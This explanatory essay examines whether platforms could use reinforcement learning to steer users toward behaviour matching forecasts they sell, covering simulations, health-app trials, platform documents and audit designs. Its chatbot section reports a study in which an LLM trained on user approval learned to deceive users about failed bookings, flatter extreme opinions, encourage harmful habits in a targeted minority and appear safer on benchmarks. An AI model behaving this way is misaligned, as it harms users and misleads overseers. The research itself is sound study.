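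In a recommender, the user's preferences play the part of the person on the path. The system values each recommendation by the reward it would bring if her preferences developed as they would have after some default recommendation. This is a path-specific objective, because it ignores any reward that a recommendation earns by way of her preferences. In Ana's case, with a discount factor of 0.9, the app valued item B at 6.6 and a steady diet of A at 5.0. If it has to assume that her later click probability will be 0.5 whatever it shows her, item B is worth only

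$$0.3+0.9\times 5.0=4.8,$$

so the app shows her A. If a friend gets her hooked on the serial anyway, the app can still follow her new tastes.

On the simulated news site, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in readers' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and added less than 15 percent to the training time. They did not stop the drift, because the networks still showed people articles they liked, and people in this simulation grow fonder of whatever they see. Even a network that recommended articles at random caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues describe a more troubling case, in which the articles that interest a user most are also the ones that would radicalise her. A system that only showed her articles that interest her would then radicalise her, even with no incentive to do so.

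### What would she have liked anyway?

The penalty and the path-specific objective both require an account of how a person's preferences would have developed without the system's influence. The simplest choice is to assume they would have stayed as they were at the start, but Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a user may become interested in politics on her own, and a system relying on that assumption would keep hiding political articles from her.

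Carroll and colleagues would ideally like to know how preferences would develop if people could see and take in everything on offer and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on such people, so the researchers use random recommendations as a stand-in. A random feed still influences people, and its influence depends on the catalogue. If 80 percent of a site's videos are pranks, the "natural" user has watched mostly pranks.

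Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines on the news site. One froze readers' preferences, another slightly strengthened each reader's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and a third simulated a random recommender. The random recommender worked marginally better than the other two. They could run it because they had written the simulation. With real users, even experiments need further assumptions to show how preferences would have developed over several steps.

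For this reason, Carroll and colleagues treat their measure as a cautious warning. A large departure from the baseline should be investigated, but its cause may be harmless, such as a feed that gave a person a lasting love of chess.

### Chatbots trained on approval

Similar incentives arise when a company trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an already safety-trained model that is small by today's standards. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and trained the chatbot to produce more like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones. They prepared about 128,000 opening situations in four settings.

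| Setting | Situation | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | A user wants to give in to a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | To claim success or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the drawbacks, so that more users tried it |
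| Politics | A question reveals the user's opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore reduced the share of such users to 2 percent. The chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Even a small minority can affect what the chatbot learns, because it can treat them differently from other users. Suppose 2 users in 100 approve only of encouragement and the other 98 only of good advice. Giving everyone good advice gets 98 approvals, and encouraging everyone gets 2. A chatbot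 that can tell the groups apart can get all 100, so training rewards it for mistreating only those two users.

Countermeasures helped less than the researchers expected. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the chatbot's scores on standard safety tests, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before the chatbot could learn from them. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and started to steer users away from making them, which is harder to detect.

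Most of this behaviour exploits wishes users already have. Williams and colleagues call it feedback gaming and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to a person. The advice setting comes closest to steering, because the chatbot's early replies change what the user does, which changes the later ratings. But the simulated users in this setting enjoy the harmful activity once they try it, so they rate the chatbot more highly. The researchers admit this is unrealistic, and the objection to the news simulations also applies here.

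Delayed reward played only a small part. Conversations lasted one or two turns, and when Williams and colleagues extended the planning to as many as ten turns, training became unstable and the harm did not increase significantly. They suspect that better long-range training methods would make manipulation more effective, but their results neither support this nor rule it out. The results do show that a system with a very short planning horizon can learn to exploit people if their immediate approval is a poor guide to what is good for them.

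Researchers have continued to train models on simulated audiences. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) study language models that compete for an audience's approval and describe the misalignment that emerges. To support using simulated people, they cite work in which language models reproduced aspects of human cognition. An audience of language models may still be easier or harder to win over than a human one.

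*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained to predict which chatbot replies would get a "love" reaction from real users. The training data was a million conversations with the Meta AI assistant, 100,000 of which had received that reaction. The replies the model scored highly were often warm and emotional, and many were farewells. The model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so the researchers judged it useful only for improving a chatbot's tone or style. A chatbot trained only on this model's scores could earn a higher score by saying an affectionate goodbye, whether or not it had answered the question.

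## Does this kind of steering work on real people?

Simulated users change in whatever way a researcher programs them to, so only experiments on people can show whether steering works outside a simulation. The experiments closest to predict-then-modify are in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), where Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan trained software to push players of three online games toward behaviour the researchers had chosen in advance.

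### Three games against a trained opponent

Training the software on people directly would have taken too many of them, so Dezfouli and colleagues worked in three steps.

1. They recorded people playing each game normally and fitted a small recurrent neural network to the records. This kind of network keeps a running summary of what has happened so far, and here it used the summary to predict each player's next move.
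2. They used reinforcement learning to train a second network, which they call the adversary, against the first. The adversary got a reward when the simulated player behaved as the researchers wanted.
3. They set the finished adversary against new people from the job site Amazon Mechanical Turk. In two of the games, the first network followed each person's moves and passed its summary to the adversary, which used it as the state.

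In the first game, people chose between two squares 100 times, and a happy or sad face showed whether each choice had won them a cent. The adversary decided before each choice which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people pick one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to place exactly 25 wins on each square.

The 157 participants chose the target 70 percent of the time, so predicting "target" every time would have been right about as often. The adversary placed wins on the target when the player was likely to pick it, and used up the other square's wins when the player was unlikely to notice them. Dezfouli and colleagues compare the 70 percent with the 50 percent that might be expected when both squares have the same number of wins. A group with randomly placed wins would have made a firmer comparison.

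The adversary needed a good model of human players. The one trained on a network that imitated people steered that network to the target choice 76 percent of the time. An adversary trained on a simple Q-learning program managed only 58 percent against the same network. Dezfouli and colleagues had records of 484 people to learn from, and a large platform has far more.

The second game tested self-control. In 350 trials, people had to press the space bar when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary could only change the order of the symbols, and it got no information about the individual player. It placed more of the rare symbols towards the end, when people made more mistakes. The 139 participants made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This was a 23 percent increase, but only about two more errors per game.

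In the third game, which was about trust, a person received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of it with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to pay back. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one adversary to earn as much as possible and tested it on 209 people. It repaid generously at first, cut repayments sharply once people trusted it, and paid back nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that made random repayments. The adversary gave up money early to make more later, so steering through delayed reward worked on real people in this game.

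The researchers also trained an adversary to be fair, and its objective resembles the one for Dan, the driver with a forecast of 9 minutes. It got no reward until the last round, when it received a penalty equal to the gap between the two players' total earnings. When it played with 155 people, the final gap was smaller than with either the selfish adversary or the random partner. So a system rewarded only for a small gap at the deadline can narrow that gap by influencing what people do.

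These games differ from predict-then-modify in important ways. The researchers set one goal for everyone instead of making a forecast for each person. In the first two games, the adversary's goal was to get as many target choices or errors as possible, not to reach a particular number. The games were also short, and the stakes were a few cents. The adversary controlled most of what mattered to the player, whereas a driver has other reasons to pick up her phone or leave it alone.

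In one respect, though, the adversary had a harder task than a platform would, because its training ended before the new players arrived, so it didn't learn from them. This supports the idea that a platform could steer the showcase drivers with a policy trained only on old records.

### Prompts that get people to walk

Researchers have run trials of health apps that prompt people to change their behaviour in daily life, over weeks or months. The participants volunteered, and most presumably wanted to become healthier, so these trials show how well prompts work on willing people.

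HeartSteps is an app that suggests short walks and breaks from long periods of sitting. Its first trial followed 44 inactive adults for 42 days, and up to five times a day the app decided at random whether to send each of them a suggestion. At the start, a walking suggestion added 271 steps in the next half hour, more than doubling the usual number. Averaged over the whole trial, it added 59 steps, or 24 percent. Five such increases a day would add about 300 steps, some of which people might otherwise have taken later in the day. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

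Text messages followed the same pattern in a six-week trial of 93 students. At first, sending any text raised that day's step count by 729, but the effect shrank over time.

In both trials, the app chose messages at random. DIAMANTE, the trial of texts that encourage walking, also tested whether a learning system chooses better. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports on 168 people with diabetes and symptoms of depression who took part for 24 weeks. One group got texts chosen by a contextual bandit, another got random texts, and a control group got only a weekly question about mood. The researchers fitted a straight line to each group's daily steps.

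| Group | Steps a day at the start | Steps a day after 24 weeks | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts chosen by the bandit | 3,197 | 3,803 | 19% |
| Random texts | 3,698 | 3,757 | 1.6% |
| Weekly mood question | 3,480 | 3,616 | 3.9% |

The bandit's group improved significantly faster than the other two, and Aguilera and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the texts more effective. But that group also started lowest and finished only 46 steps ahead of the group that got random texts. Step counts varied so much between people in this trial that two groups of about 55 would typically start about 425 steps apart by chance. If people who start low tend to recover without help, some of the gain did not come from the texts.

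People in the bandit's group also got a motivational text on 91 percent of days, compared with 76 percent in the random group, and they got more feedback on their steps. So the trial can't separate the benefit of better-chosen texts from the benefit of more texts. The trial also found no significant difference between the groups among people recruited online, who made up almost two thirds of the sample. The advantage came mainly from patients at public clinics in San Francisco, whose steps rose by 31 percent with the bandit's texts.

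Chance differences between groups are usually smaller in a larger trial. PEARL, a Google trial that personalised the wording and timing of pop-up messages in the Fitbit app, enrolled 13,463 people in 2024, according to the copy of its registry entry in Tundra Space's *Evaluating PEARL*. If their step counts varied as much as those of the people in DIAMANTE, dividing them into four equal groups would typically leave the groups only about 55 steps apart at the start. The *Journal of Medical Internet Research* accepted the results for publication in August 2026, as *A Personalized Exercise Assistant using Reinforcement Learning (PEARL)* (2026). They should be a better guide than DIAMANTE to whether reinforcement learning works better than simpler prompts.

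Other comparisons are weaker evidence that learning matters. *Encouraging Physical Activity in Patients With Diabetes*, a pilot study of an earlier system, found that messages chosen by reinforcement learning got patients to walk longer and faster, while sending the same reminder every week didn't help and annoyed them. The chosen messages depended on each patient's recent activity, so a fixed rule that varied the messages might have worked as well.

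*NudgeRank* (2024) describes a system that sent 1.12 million personalised health messages in 12 weeks. In one group, people who got the messages took 179 more steps a day than people who didn't, an increase of 6.2 percent. In another group, the difference was 73 steps, or 1.9 percent. People who opened more messages also walked more, but that may only be because active people are more interested in messages about walking.

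### Did the app learn, or was it lucky?

Even if people walk more, the app may not have learned anything about them. A learning app chooses partly at random, and a run of lucky results can make its estimates look as if it has discovered what works for someone. Susan Murphy, a statistician at Harvard who helped to design HeartSteps, worked on a test for this with Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Did we personalize?*

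They applied it to a later HeartSteps trial, in which 91 people with mildly high blood pressure used a learning version of the app. Five times a day, the app chose whether to suggest some activity, and its reward was the logarithm of the number of steps in the next half hour. It kept a separate model for each person. For everyone with enough data, 63 people in all, the researchers calculated how often the app estimated that sending a suggestion was better than not sending one:

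$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\bigl(\hat\Delta_t>0\bigr).$$

Here $\hat\Delta_t$ is the estimated advantage of sending at time $t$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if that advantage is positive and 0 otherwise. A score near one half suggests that the app found no consistent advantage either way. The researchers judged that the app seemed to have personalised for a person if their score was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and 18 people met this criterion.

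To find out how many people would appear to get personal treatment by luck, they made a simulated copy of each person. Each copy had the same recorded circumstances and the same unexplained ups and downs in walking, but suggestions had no effect on it. They then ran the app on all the copies 500 times, with new random choices each time. In about 20 percent of these runs, at least 18 copies appeared to get personal treatment, so the original total of 18 could easily be luck.

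The result looks better for the app when the two kinds of score are counted separately. The app had estimated that sending a suggestion was nearly always better for 17 of the 18 people, more than in any repeat. Many of the copies with extreme scores were ones for whom the app wrongly estimated that suggestions did harm. When Ghosh and colleagues tested the 18 people individually, 13 had scores that rarely arose by chance.

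They also asked which parts of the state the app had learned to use. For 39 of 60 people, its estimates depended consistently on how regular the person's activity was at that time of day, far more people than in any repeat. The designers had also expected how much a person used the app to matter, but that seemed to affect the estimates for only 4 of 43 people, fewer than chance would produce.

Part of what the app learned was that suggestions helped some people almost all the time. A much simpler app that sent everyone frequent suggestions would have helped those people too. The test also can't show whether the app's learning made anyone walk more.

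In *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the same test on Oralytics, an app that encourages people to brush their teeth. Twice a day for 70 days, the app's algorithm decided whether to send each participant a prompt. Its reward combined the quality of the next brushing, which an electric toothbrush recorded, with an estimate of how a prompt would affect later behaviour. The algorithm pooled all participants' data and updated its policy weekly.

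In the data from 72 participants, the researchers found evidence of real learning in some states but not in others.

- In the evening, the app learned that a prompt helped people who had been brushing for only about 28 seconds, had received few prompts recently and hadn't opened the app the day before.
- In the morning, it learned that a prompt didn't help people who had been brushing for about 100 seconds, had received more prompts and had opened the app.
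- It also seemed to learn that a morning prompt helped poor brushers who had received more prompts and hadn't opened the app, but this was probably luck.

The trial doesn't show how much the prompts improved brushing, because every participant got the app and there was no comparison group (*Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation*, 2024).

Trella and colleagues also used their data to simulate a version of Oralytics that learned a separate policy for each person. Simulated participants brushed for an average of 69.4 seconds with separate policies and 69.7 seconds with the pooled one. Even 140 decisions per person weren't enough for individual learning to do better than pooling. This is evidence against the idea that a predict-then-modify system would discover each driver's quirks in a week, though a platform that gets more responses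 per person, or less noisy ones, might do better.

### A week of edited news feeds

Shmueli and Tafti cite a Facebook experiment as evidence that platforms can modify behaviour. For one week in January 2012, Facebook left some posts out of the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, others saw fewer negative ones, and control groups lost the same share of posts at random. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported the results in 2014 in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*.

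People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words in their own posts, and the same was true of negative posts and words. The larger effect was about one word in a thousand. Its standardised effect size, which is the difference between groups divided by the usual variation between people, was 0.02, and researchers often call 0.2 small.

The experiment shows that a platform can change what people write by changing what they read, and that a very large sample can reveal a change too small for any user to notice. It doesn't show that people felt any different, since they may have matched their friends' tone out of politeness. Facebook used a fixed rule. A system that learned which posts affected each person might have had a stronger effect, but the experiment didn't test one.

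Live tests at Douyin, Kuaishou and YouTube also found small effects. STEPS raised active days at Douyin, Kuaishou's retention system raised visits, and YouTube's recommender raised viewing time, each by less than 1 percent. These tests compare a new system with an older one that engineers had already tuned, so they understate how much a feed or a stream of notifications affects people compared with having none.

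Steering could lead people to watch another video, come back more often for months or come to like different things, and these are separate effects. YouTube's tests measured viewing, which can rise without any change in habits. Kuaishou's result is better evidence of a habit, because much of the gain in visits appeared after day 80. None of these tests measured whether people's preferences had changed, and the evidence that training can find ways to change them still comes from simulations.

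### Fatigue, quitting and playing the system

People get used to prompts, and designers of health apps plan for it. The learning version of HeartSteps keeps a running count of recent suggestions, which it calls the dosage:

$$X_t=0.95\,X_{t-1}+\text{(1 if the app has just sent a suggestion, otherwise 0)}.$$

With five decisions a day, a suggestion loses half its weight in just under three days. The app uses the dosage to adjust how large the estimated benefit must be before it favours sending another suggestion. This lets a bandit account for later harm without planning whole sequences. The app also keeps the probability of sending between 20 and 80 percent.

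Many messages can't work because people don't open them. *NudgeRank* reports that people opened 13 percent of its messages, about three times the usual rate.

Other users leave altogether. DIAMANTE recruited 195 people but dropped 13 who never installed the app or deleted it immediately, and excluded 9 more with too little step data or none. Its results therefore describe people who kept the app. A customer studying a showcase sample would have the same problem if the platform left out users who had quit.

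Oralytics had a related weakness. A participant's phone collected a new schedule of prompts only when they opened the app. Someone who stopped opening it would keep getting prompts from an old schedule, so the system had less control over people who were losing interest.

Users who know that a system learns from them can also try to train it. If Ana wants fewer evening notifications, she can ignore them until a system rewarded for opens stops sending them. This might not work against predict-then-modify. If the system forecasts 12 minutes of use and she ignores notifications to keep her use at 6, her use stays below the forecast and the system tries something else. To make it stop sending notifications, she would have to use the app for longer than the forecast, which she doesn't know.

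The trust game offers some evidence about people who think ahead. Players could expect a selfish partner to repay nothing in the last round, which Dezfouli and colleagues note can make investors cautious. The selfish adversary still came out ahead. But players had only ten rounds to work out an unfamiliar partner's strategy, while users of a real app have months and can share what they notice with each other.

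### What effects of this size would do to prediction error

The driver example gives a rough idea of how much these effects would help a platform. In that example, the expected squared error without steering was 6.5, and individual drivers typically differed from their group by 2 minutes. An effect of 0.02 standard deviations, as in Facebook's experiment, would raise a driver's use by 0.04 minutes.

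In DIAMANTE, the group that received the bandit's texts gained 470 more steps a day than the control group. The standard deviation of people's averages was about 2,240 steps, so the effect was about 0.21 standard deviations, which would be 0.42 minutes of app use. This estimate is on the high side, given that the groups differed at the start.

| Effect on app use | Shift in minutes | Expected squared error |
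|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.5 |
| As large as in Facebook's experiment | 0.04 | 6.38 |
| As large as in DIAMANTE | 0.42 | 5.42 |
| Large enough to cancel the bias | 1.5 | 4.25 |

An effect like Facebook's would hardly matter, while one like DIAMANTE's would cut the error by about a sixth. That could be enough to win a close contest between two platforms, but not to make a bad model look excellent. The comparison is crude because going for a walk takes more effort than looking at a phone that has just buzzed, so notifications may change app use more than texts change walking.

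Cutting the error by more than half would also require the platform to reduce the noise by correcting chance changes in both directions. None of the health trials tested this, because their aim was to get everyone to walk more or brush better, which gave no reason to hold anyone back. The fair adversary in the trust game is the closest test of steering towards a balance, but it only had to steer one person at a time for ten rounds.

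There is also little evidence that the effects last once the prompts stop. DIAMANTE's participants got texts until the end of the 24 weeks, and Aguilera and colleagues report no step counts after that. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026) describes a longer trial that will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks, but they too will stay in their assigned groups throughout.

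A platform that only has to pass a seven-day test doesn't need a lasting effect. In the first HeartSteps trial and the trial with students, people responded most strongly at the start, before they got used to the messages. Fatigue would make it harder to steer drivers for a year, but a seven-day test could end before fatigue set in.

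## Has any platform been shown to do this, and how could anyone tell?

The public evidence doesn't show that any platform practises predict-then-modify. To show it, someone would have to establish that a platform predicts what its users will do, uses reinforcement learning to change what they do, and rewards the software when their behaviour matches the platform's earlier predictions. Companies' own documents show the first two, but there is no public evidence of the third.

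### Predictions for sale

Facebook's "loyalty prediction" is the best-known example of a platform offering customers forecasts of its users' behaviour. The Intercept reported that, according to a leaked document, the forecasts drew on people's location, devices, Wi-Fi networks, video viewing and friendships, including how similar people were to their friends. The document also listed gradient boosted decision trees among the methods Facebook used for advertising. This supervised learning method fits many small decision rules to past records. It can estimate who is about to change car brands, but it doesn't choose what to show that person next.

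Google's forecasts are easier to examine because the company publishes their definitions. *Predictive metrics*, a help page for Google Analytics, defines purchase probability as the chance that someone active in the last 28 days will log a specific event, such as a purchase, within the next 7 days. Churn probability is the chance that someone active in the last 7 days will not be active in the next 7. A third metric estimates how much a recently active user will spend over the next 28 days. So each forecast covers a fixed period and has an outcome that a customer can check afterwards, much like the scores in the driver example.

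As with loyalty prediction, though, a customer may buy a forecast in order to prevent what it predicts. Google suggested using churn probability to retain users who might not return. Suppose a forecast correctly gives each of 100 users an 80 percent chance of leaving a site. Its expected squared error is 0.16. If the site's owner sends them offers that halve the number who leave, the error rises to 0.40, even though the owner got the result they wanted.

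Meta, which owns Facebook, now uses its predictions to sell advertisements. Meta's *Bidding overview* explains that its auction combines an advertiser's bid with the probability that the ad will get the result the advertiser wants, such as a click. Meta's *Optimized Cost Per Mille Ads* describes a system that bids automatically for the showings most likely to produce that result. The advertiser pays for showings or results and doesn't need to see the probability for any one person, which stays within Meta's system.

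Meta also lets advertisers bid on a predicted "unique audience reach", the number of different people who will see an advertisement. This comes close to selling a forecast and then making it true. If Meta has predicted a reach of one million and only 900,000 people have seen the advertisement, Meta can show it to more people. But this is what the advertiser wants, and it changes what Meta delivers without requiring anyone to click, buy or drive differently.

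### The missing reward

The evidence that platforms use reinforcement learning to change behaviour is strong for a handful of companies. Engineers at Facebook, ByteDance, LinkedIn, YouTube and Kuaishou have described their own systems, and several of them reported live tests in which people visited or watched slightly more. The evidence is weaker for other companies. In *Barriers for Academic Data Science Research*, Greene, Martens and Shmueli name TikTok, Instagram and Pandora as platforms that use interactive data to choose a recommendation policy, but they cite the YouTube paper and an academic study of recommendation methods, neither of which is a first-hand account of what those three companies run.

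None of these sources describes a reward for making a user match an earlier forecast. Shmueli and Tafti don't claim to have found one, and neither the account of Facebook's leaked document nor Google's and Meta's product pages mention one. Evidence of one could include a reward formula that contains a stored prediction, an instruction to a team to reduce its error this way, or a log in which the notifications change direction once a driver passes her forecast. Testimony from someone who built such a system would also be strong evidence.

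The lack of published papers showing a platform doing this is probably weak evidence that none does, because a company that deceived its customers would be unlikely to submit the method to a conference. Internal documents released through lawsuits, investigations or leaks would be better evidence, and a thorough search of them could raise or lower the odds considerably. Until such a document turns up, Shmueli and Tafti's claim that this is "likely to occur" is a judgement about motive and capability.

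### Would it pay?

Advertising gives platforms a weaker motive to match forecasts than suspected. Meta's *Cost Per Action Ads* describes a billing option under which the advertiser pays per result. If an advertiser offers $1.50 per click and Meta predicts that 2 percent of people will click, a thousand showings should bring 20 clicks and $30. If only 10 people click, Meta gets $15 for showings that it might have sold for more, so it has a reason to push clicks up toward the forecast. But if 25 people click, it gets $37.50. A system that matched the forecast would hold clicks down to 20 and lose Meta $7.50.

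Charging each time an ad is shown makes little difference, since an advertiser who gets more clicks than expected will probably come back. A company earning tens of billions of dollars from results would need a good reason to prefer accuracy. PPC Land, an advertising trade site, reports that Meta's automated campaign suite passed an annual revenue run-rate of $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

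The insurer in the driver example gives platforms such a reason, because it chooses between them by comparing their errors. Whether steering earns more than honesty depends on how long the insurer takes to notice. Suppose an honest platform has a 30 percent chance of winning the contract and would keep it for 36 months, while a platform that steers has an 80 percent chance but loses the contract once the insurer notices. The honest platform earns an average of 10.8 months of revenue. The steering platform averages 2.4 months if the insurer notices after 3 months, and 19.2 if it takes two years. The two strategies earn the same on average if the insurer notices after 13.5 months.

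An insurer that could measure app use for itself would notice quickly. In the earlier example, the showcase error was 2.25 and the error for unsteered drivers was 6.5. The average error over 100 unsteered drivers would almost always fall between 4 and 9, so one week of errors in that range would be enough to raise questions. But the platform measures app use, and the insurer mostly sees claims. If 5 percent of drivers make a claim each year, 100 drivers produce about five claims, which is far too few to check the scores. Faking a prediction about purchases on the customer's own website is much riskier, because the customer has its own records of those purchases.

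To match its forecasts, a system has to reduce app use by people like Eva, whose forecast was low, and a platform that depends on attention loses some engagement each time. For a showcase, the loss is tiny. If the sample contains 1,000 of a platform's million drivers, halving their app use for a week would reduce that week's total by 0.05 percent. The platform would lose far more engagement by steering everyone whose score it sells, month after month. So the incentives favour a short showcase for a new customer who can't check the results, and they look poor for almost anything longer or more open to checking.

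### Can a customer's A/B test reveal it?

Shmueli and Tafti argue that a customer's A/B test is unlikely to reveal the steering. Random assignment spreads the steered users across both versions, so the effect of steering cancels when the customer compares the averages. They add that the test statistic and its significance are unaffected.

The argument works if steering changes everyone's behaviour by the same amount. Suppose the insurer tests a safety message that cuts app use from 6 minutes to 4. If the platform then sends every driver a burst of notifications that adds 3 minutes, drivers without the message use the app for 9 minutes and drivers with it use the app for 7, so the difference is still 2 minutes.

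Predict-then-modify doesn't push everyone by the same amount, however. It pushes according to the gap that remains, and the safety message changes the gap. The calculation that follows is not in their paper. Let $y$ be a driver's use without the message or any steering, $\tau$ the message's true effect, $\hat y$ a forecast made before the test, and $s$ the share of each gap that the system closes. Use with and without the message is then

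$$(1-s)(y+\tau)+s\hat y\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-s)y+s\hat y,$$

and the difference between them is $(1-s)\tau$. If the system closes half of each gap, a true effect of 2 shrinks to 1.

Ana and Ben show why. Ana would use the app for 6 minutes, and the system forecasts 12. If the system closes half of that gap, she uses it for 9 minutes, or 8 if she got the safety message. Ben would use it for 5 minutes and his forecast is 2, so he ends at 3.5, or 2.5 with the message. The system pushes Ana's use up and Ben's down, but in both cases it halves the message's effect, from 2 minutes to 1.

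Steering can also change the effect's statistical significance. If every driver has the same forecast and steering halves each driver's distance from it, the effect and the standard deviation both halve, so the test statistic stays the same, as Shmueli and Tafti say. But forecasts normally differ between drivers. Suppose the forecasts have a variance of 5 and drivers vary around their own forecasts with a variance of 4. Steering cuts the 4 to 1, so the total variance falls only from 9 to 6 while the effect halves. The insurer would then need about 2.7 times as many drivers to detect the effect.

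So a test result can be distorted without showing why. The insurer sees that the message reduces app use by 1 minute, which is a believable effect. It would need other evidence that the reduction should be 2 minutes, perhaps from an earlier trial on drivers whom nobody was steering, and even then the two groups of drivers might differ. If the platform steers only 5 percent of the drivers in the test, the measured effect is 1.95 minutes, which no one would question. The distortion also mostly disappears if the platform makes new forecasts after the messages go out, since these would already account for the message's effect.

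### A test that could work

The insurer needs an experiment on the steering itself. The insurer would ask an outside auditor to choose the drivers, so that the platform can't pick easy ones, and to copy every forecast before the week begins. Locking the forecasts this way prevents the platform from quietly improving them later, but it doesn't prevent steering, which works best with forecasts that don't change.

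The auditor would then exempt a random half of the drivers from behaviour modification. These drivers should still get notifications, under the ordinary rules in force when the platform collected the training data. Without notifications, their app use would probably collapse, and the forecasts would look bad for that reason alone. The weakness is that another team's software may keep modifying an exempted driver's behaviour. Greene and colleagues quote YouTube's engineers, who wrote that there were "multiple agents in our system, many of which we do not have control over".

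After seven days, the auditor compares the errors of the two halves. The number of drivers needed depends on how strong the steering is. The figures below are based on the earlier driver example and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, assuming that errors roughly follow a bell curve.

| Strength of steering | Error, steered drivers | Error, exempt drivers | Drivers needed in each half |
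|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the bias and halves the noise | 2.25 | 6.5 | About 40 |
| As strong as the texts in DIAMANTE | 5.42 | 6.5 | About 900 |
| As strong as Facebook's 2012 experiment | 6.38 | 6.5 | About 82,000 |

A test of a few hundred drivers would let the insurer detect steering strong enough to make a bad model look excellent. Any steering the test missed would not reduce the model's error much.

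A smaller error among the steered drivers still doesn't prove that anyone rewarded the system for it. Russell suggests that an ordinary feed might make people more predictable as a by-product of optimising for clicks. The direction of the change helps distinguish the two explanations, because only a system rewarded for accuracy should reduce usage among people like Eva. Averages across all drivers would hide this reduction, so the auditor has to compare drivers with similar forecasts.

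The auditor would next read the reward code. If the formula includes the gap between use and a stored forecast, that nearly settles the case, provided the auditor saw the code that ran that week. A formula without that term wouldn't rule out steering, because a manager who kept whichever notification policy produced the smallest error could still favour it, much like the outer training loop that Krueger and colleagues tested. The auditor would find evidence of that in meeting notes.

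Treatment logs could show whether two drivers in nearly the same situation got different notifications because their forecasts differed. This is hard to establish because the platform computed the forecasts from the same profiles that guide its notifications. A driver with a high forecast may get more messages only because she has always opened them. The logs would also miss any treatments the platform didn't record.

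An auditor with enough access could get around that by changing the forecasts. The auditor would pick some drivers at random, secretly lower their stored forecasts by 2 minutes, and change nothing else. A system built for clicks will treat these drivers as before. A system that closes half the gap between forecast and use will reduce their use by about 1 minute. If use typically varies by 2 minutes, a comparison of roughly 60 drivers on each side could detect that reduction. Raising the forecasts would work equally well statistically, but it might put people in danger. The method would miss a system that ignored the stored file and recomputed the forecasts.

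The platform might also find out about the audit and switch the steering off for the week. This works only if the audit and the sales demonstration are separate. If the audit covers the demonstration, the insurer sees the model's error without steering before it buys.

### Why outsiders can't run it

Every step beyond locking the forecasts needs the platform's cooperation. Greene and colleagues argue that university researchers are effectively barred from studying how platforms modify behaviour. Researchers need records of what people did, records of what the platform's software did to them, and details of how the software chose its actions, including its states, rewards and policy. They can usually get only the publicly visible records of what people did.

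Researchers can lose access even to data on users' behaviour. Martens and political science colleagues collected Facebook "likes" from more than 6,500 consenting people in Flanders between March and June 2018 and found, for example, that a taste for alternative rock predicted voting for the left. Reviewers asked for follow-up work, but by August Facebook had closed the access the researchers would have used. New York University researchers later had about 6,500 volunteers share the political advertisements Facebook showed them, and Greene and colleagues report that the company thwarted that project too, despite the users' consent. Social Science One, a partnership based at Harvard, had more success. Facebook committed to sharing more than a petabyte of data with researchers, but the data released seem to support only broad findings about groups and trends.

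Missing records of the software's behaviour can spoil a study that looks sound. Greene and colleagues discuss an experiment on a dating site, in which people who could browse anonymously got fewer matches because the people they looked at never saw that they had visited. If the site's recommender used those hidden visits, it might suggest the anonymous visitors to the people they had viewed, which would partly offset the effect of anonymity. The researchers would then measure the combined effect of anonymity and the recommender's response to it. The insurer has the same difficulty with its safety message.

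Building a copy of the platform doesn't help much, because a mock-up can't reproduce its scale or its networks of friends. Other researchers also can't repeat a study unless the platform runs the same software again. Greene and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which academics can't gather evidence about large-scale behaviour modification, and others can then cite the lack of evidence as a reason not to fund the research or pass laws that would allow it.

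They propose that platforms disclose the purpose of each behaviour modification system, whom it affects, which kinds of treatment and algorithm it uses, and how it connects to other functions such as prediction engines. The last item is the one an investigator of predict-then-modify would want. They also propose letting outside researchers run experiments on some users, with approval from an ethics board. They doubt that access to a platform's code would help, which seems right for the whole codebase. But a reward formula may be only a few lines long, and those lines could settle whether the platform uses predict-then-modify.

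### What European law would reach

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives regulators more access than any researcher has had. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, assess the risks their systems create, and undergo independent audits every year. If a forecast were one of the main reasons Ana saw a post, the platform would have to say so. But a general description of these parameters need not include the reward formula, and it's unclear whether deciding when and how often to send notifications counts as recommendation.

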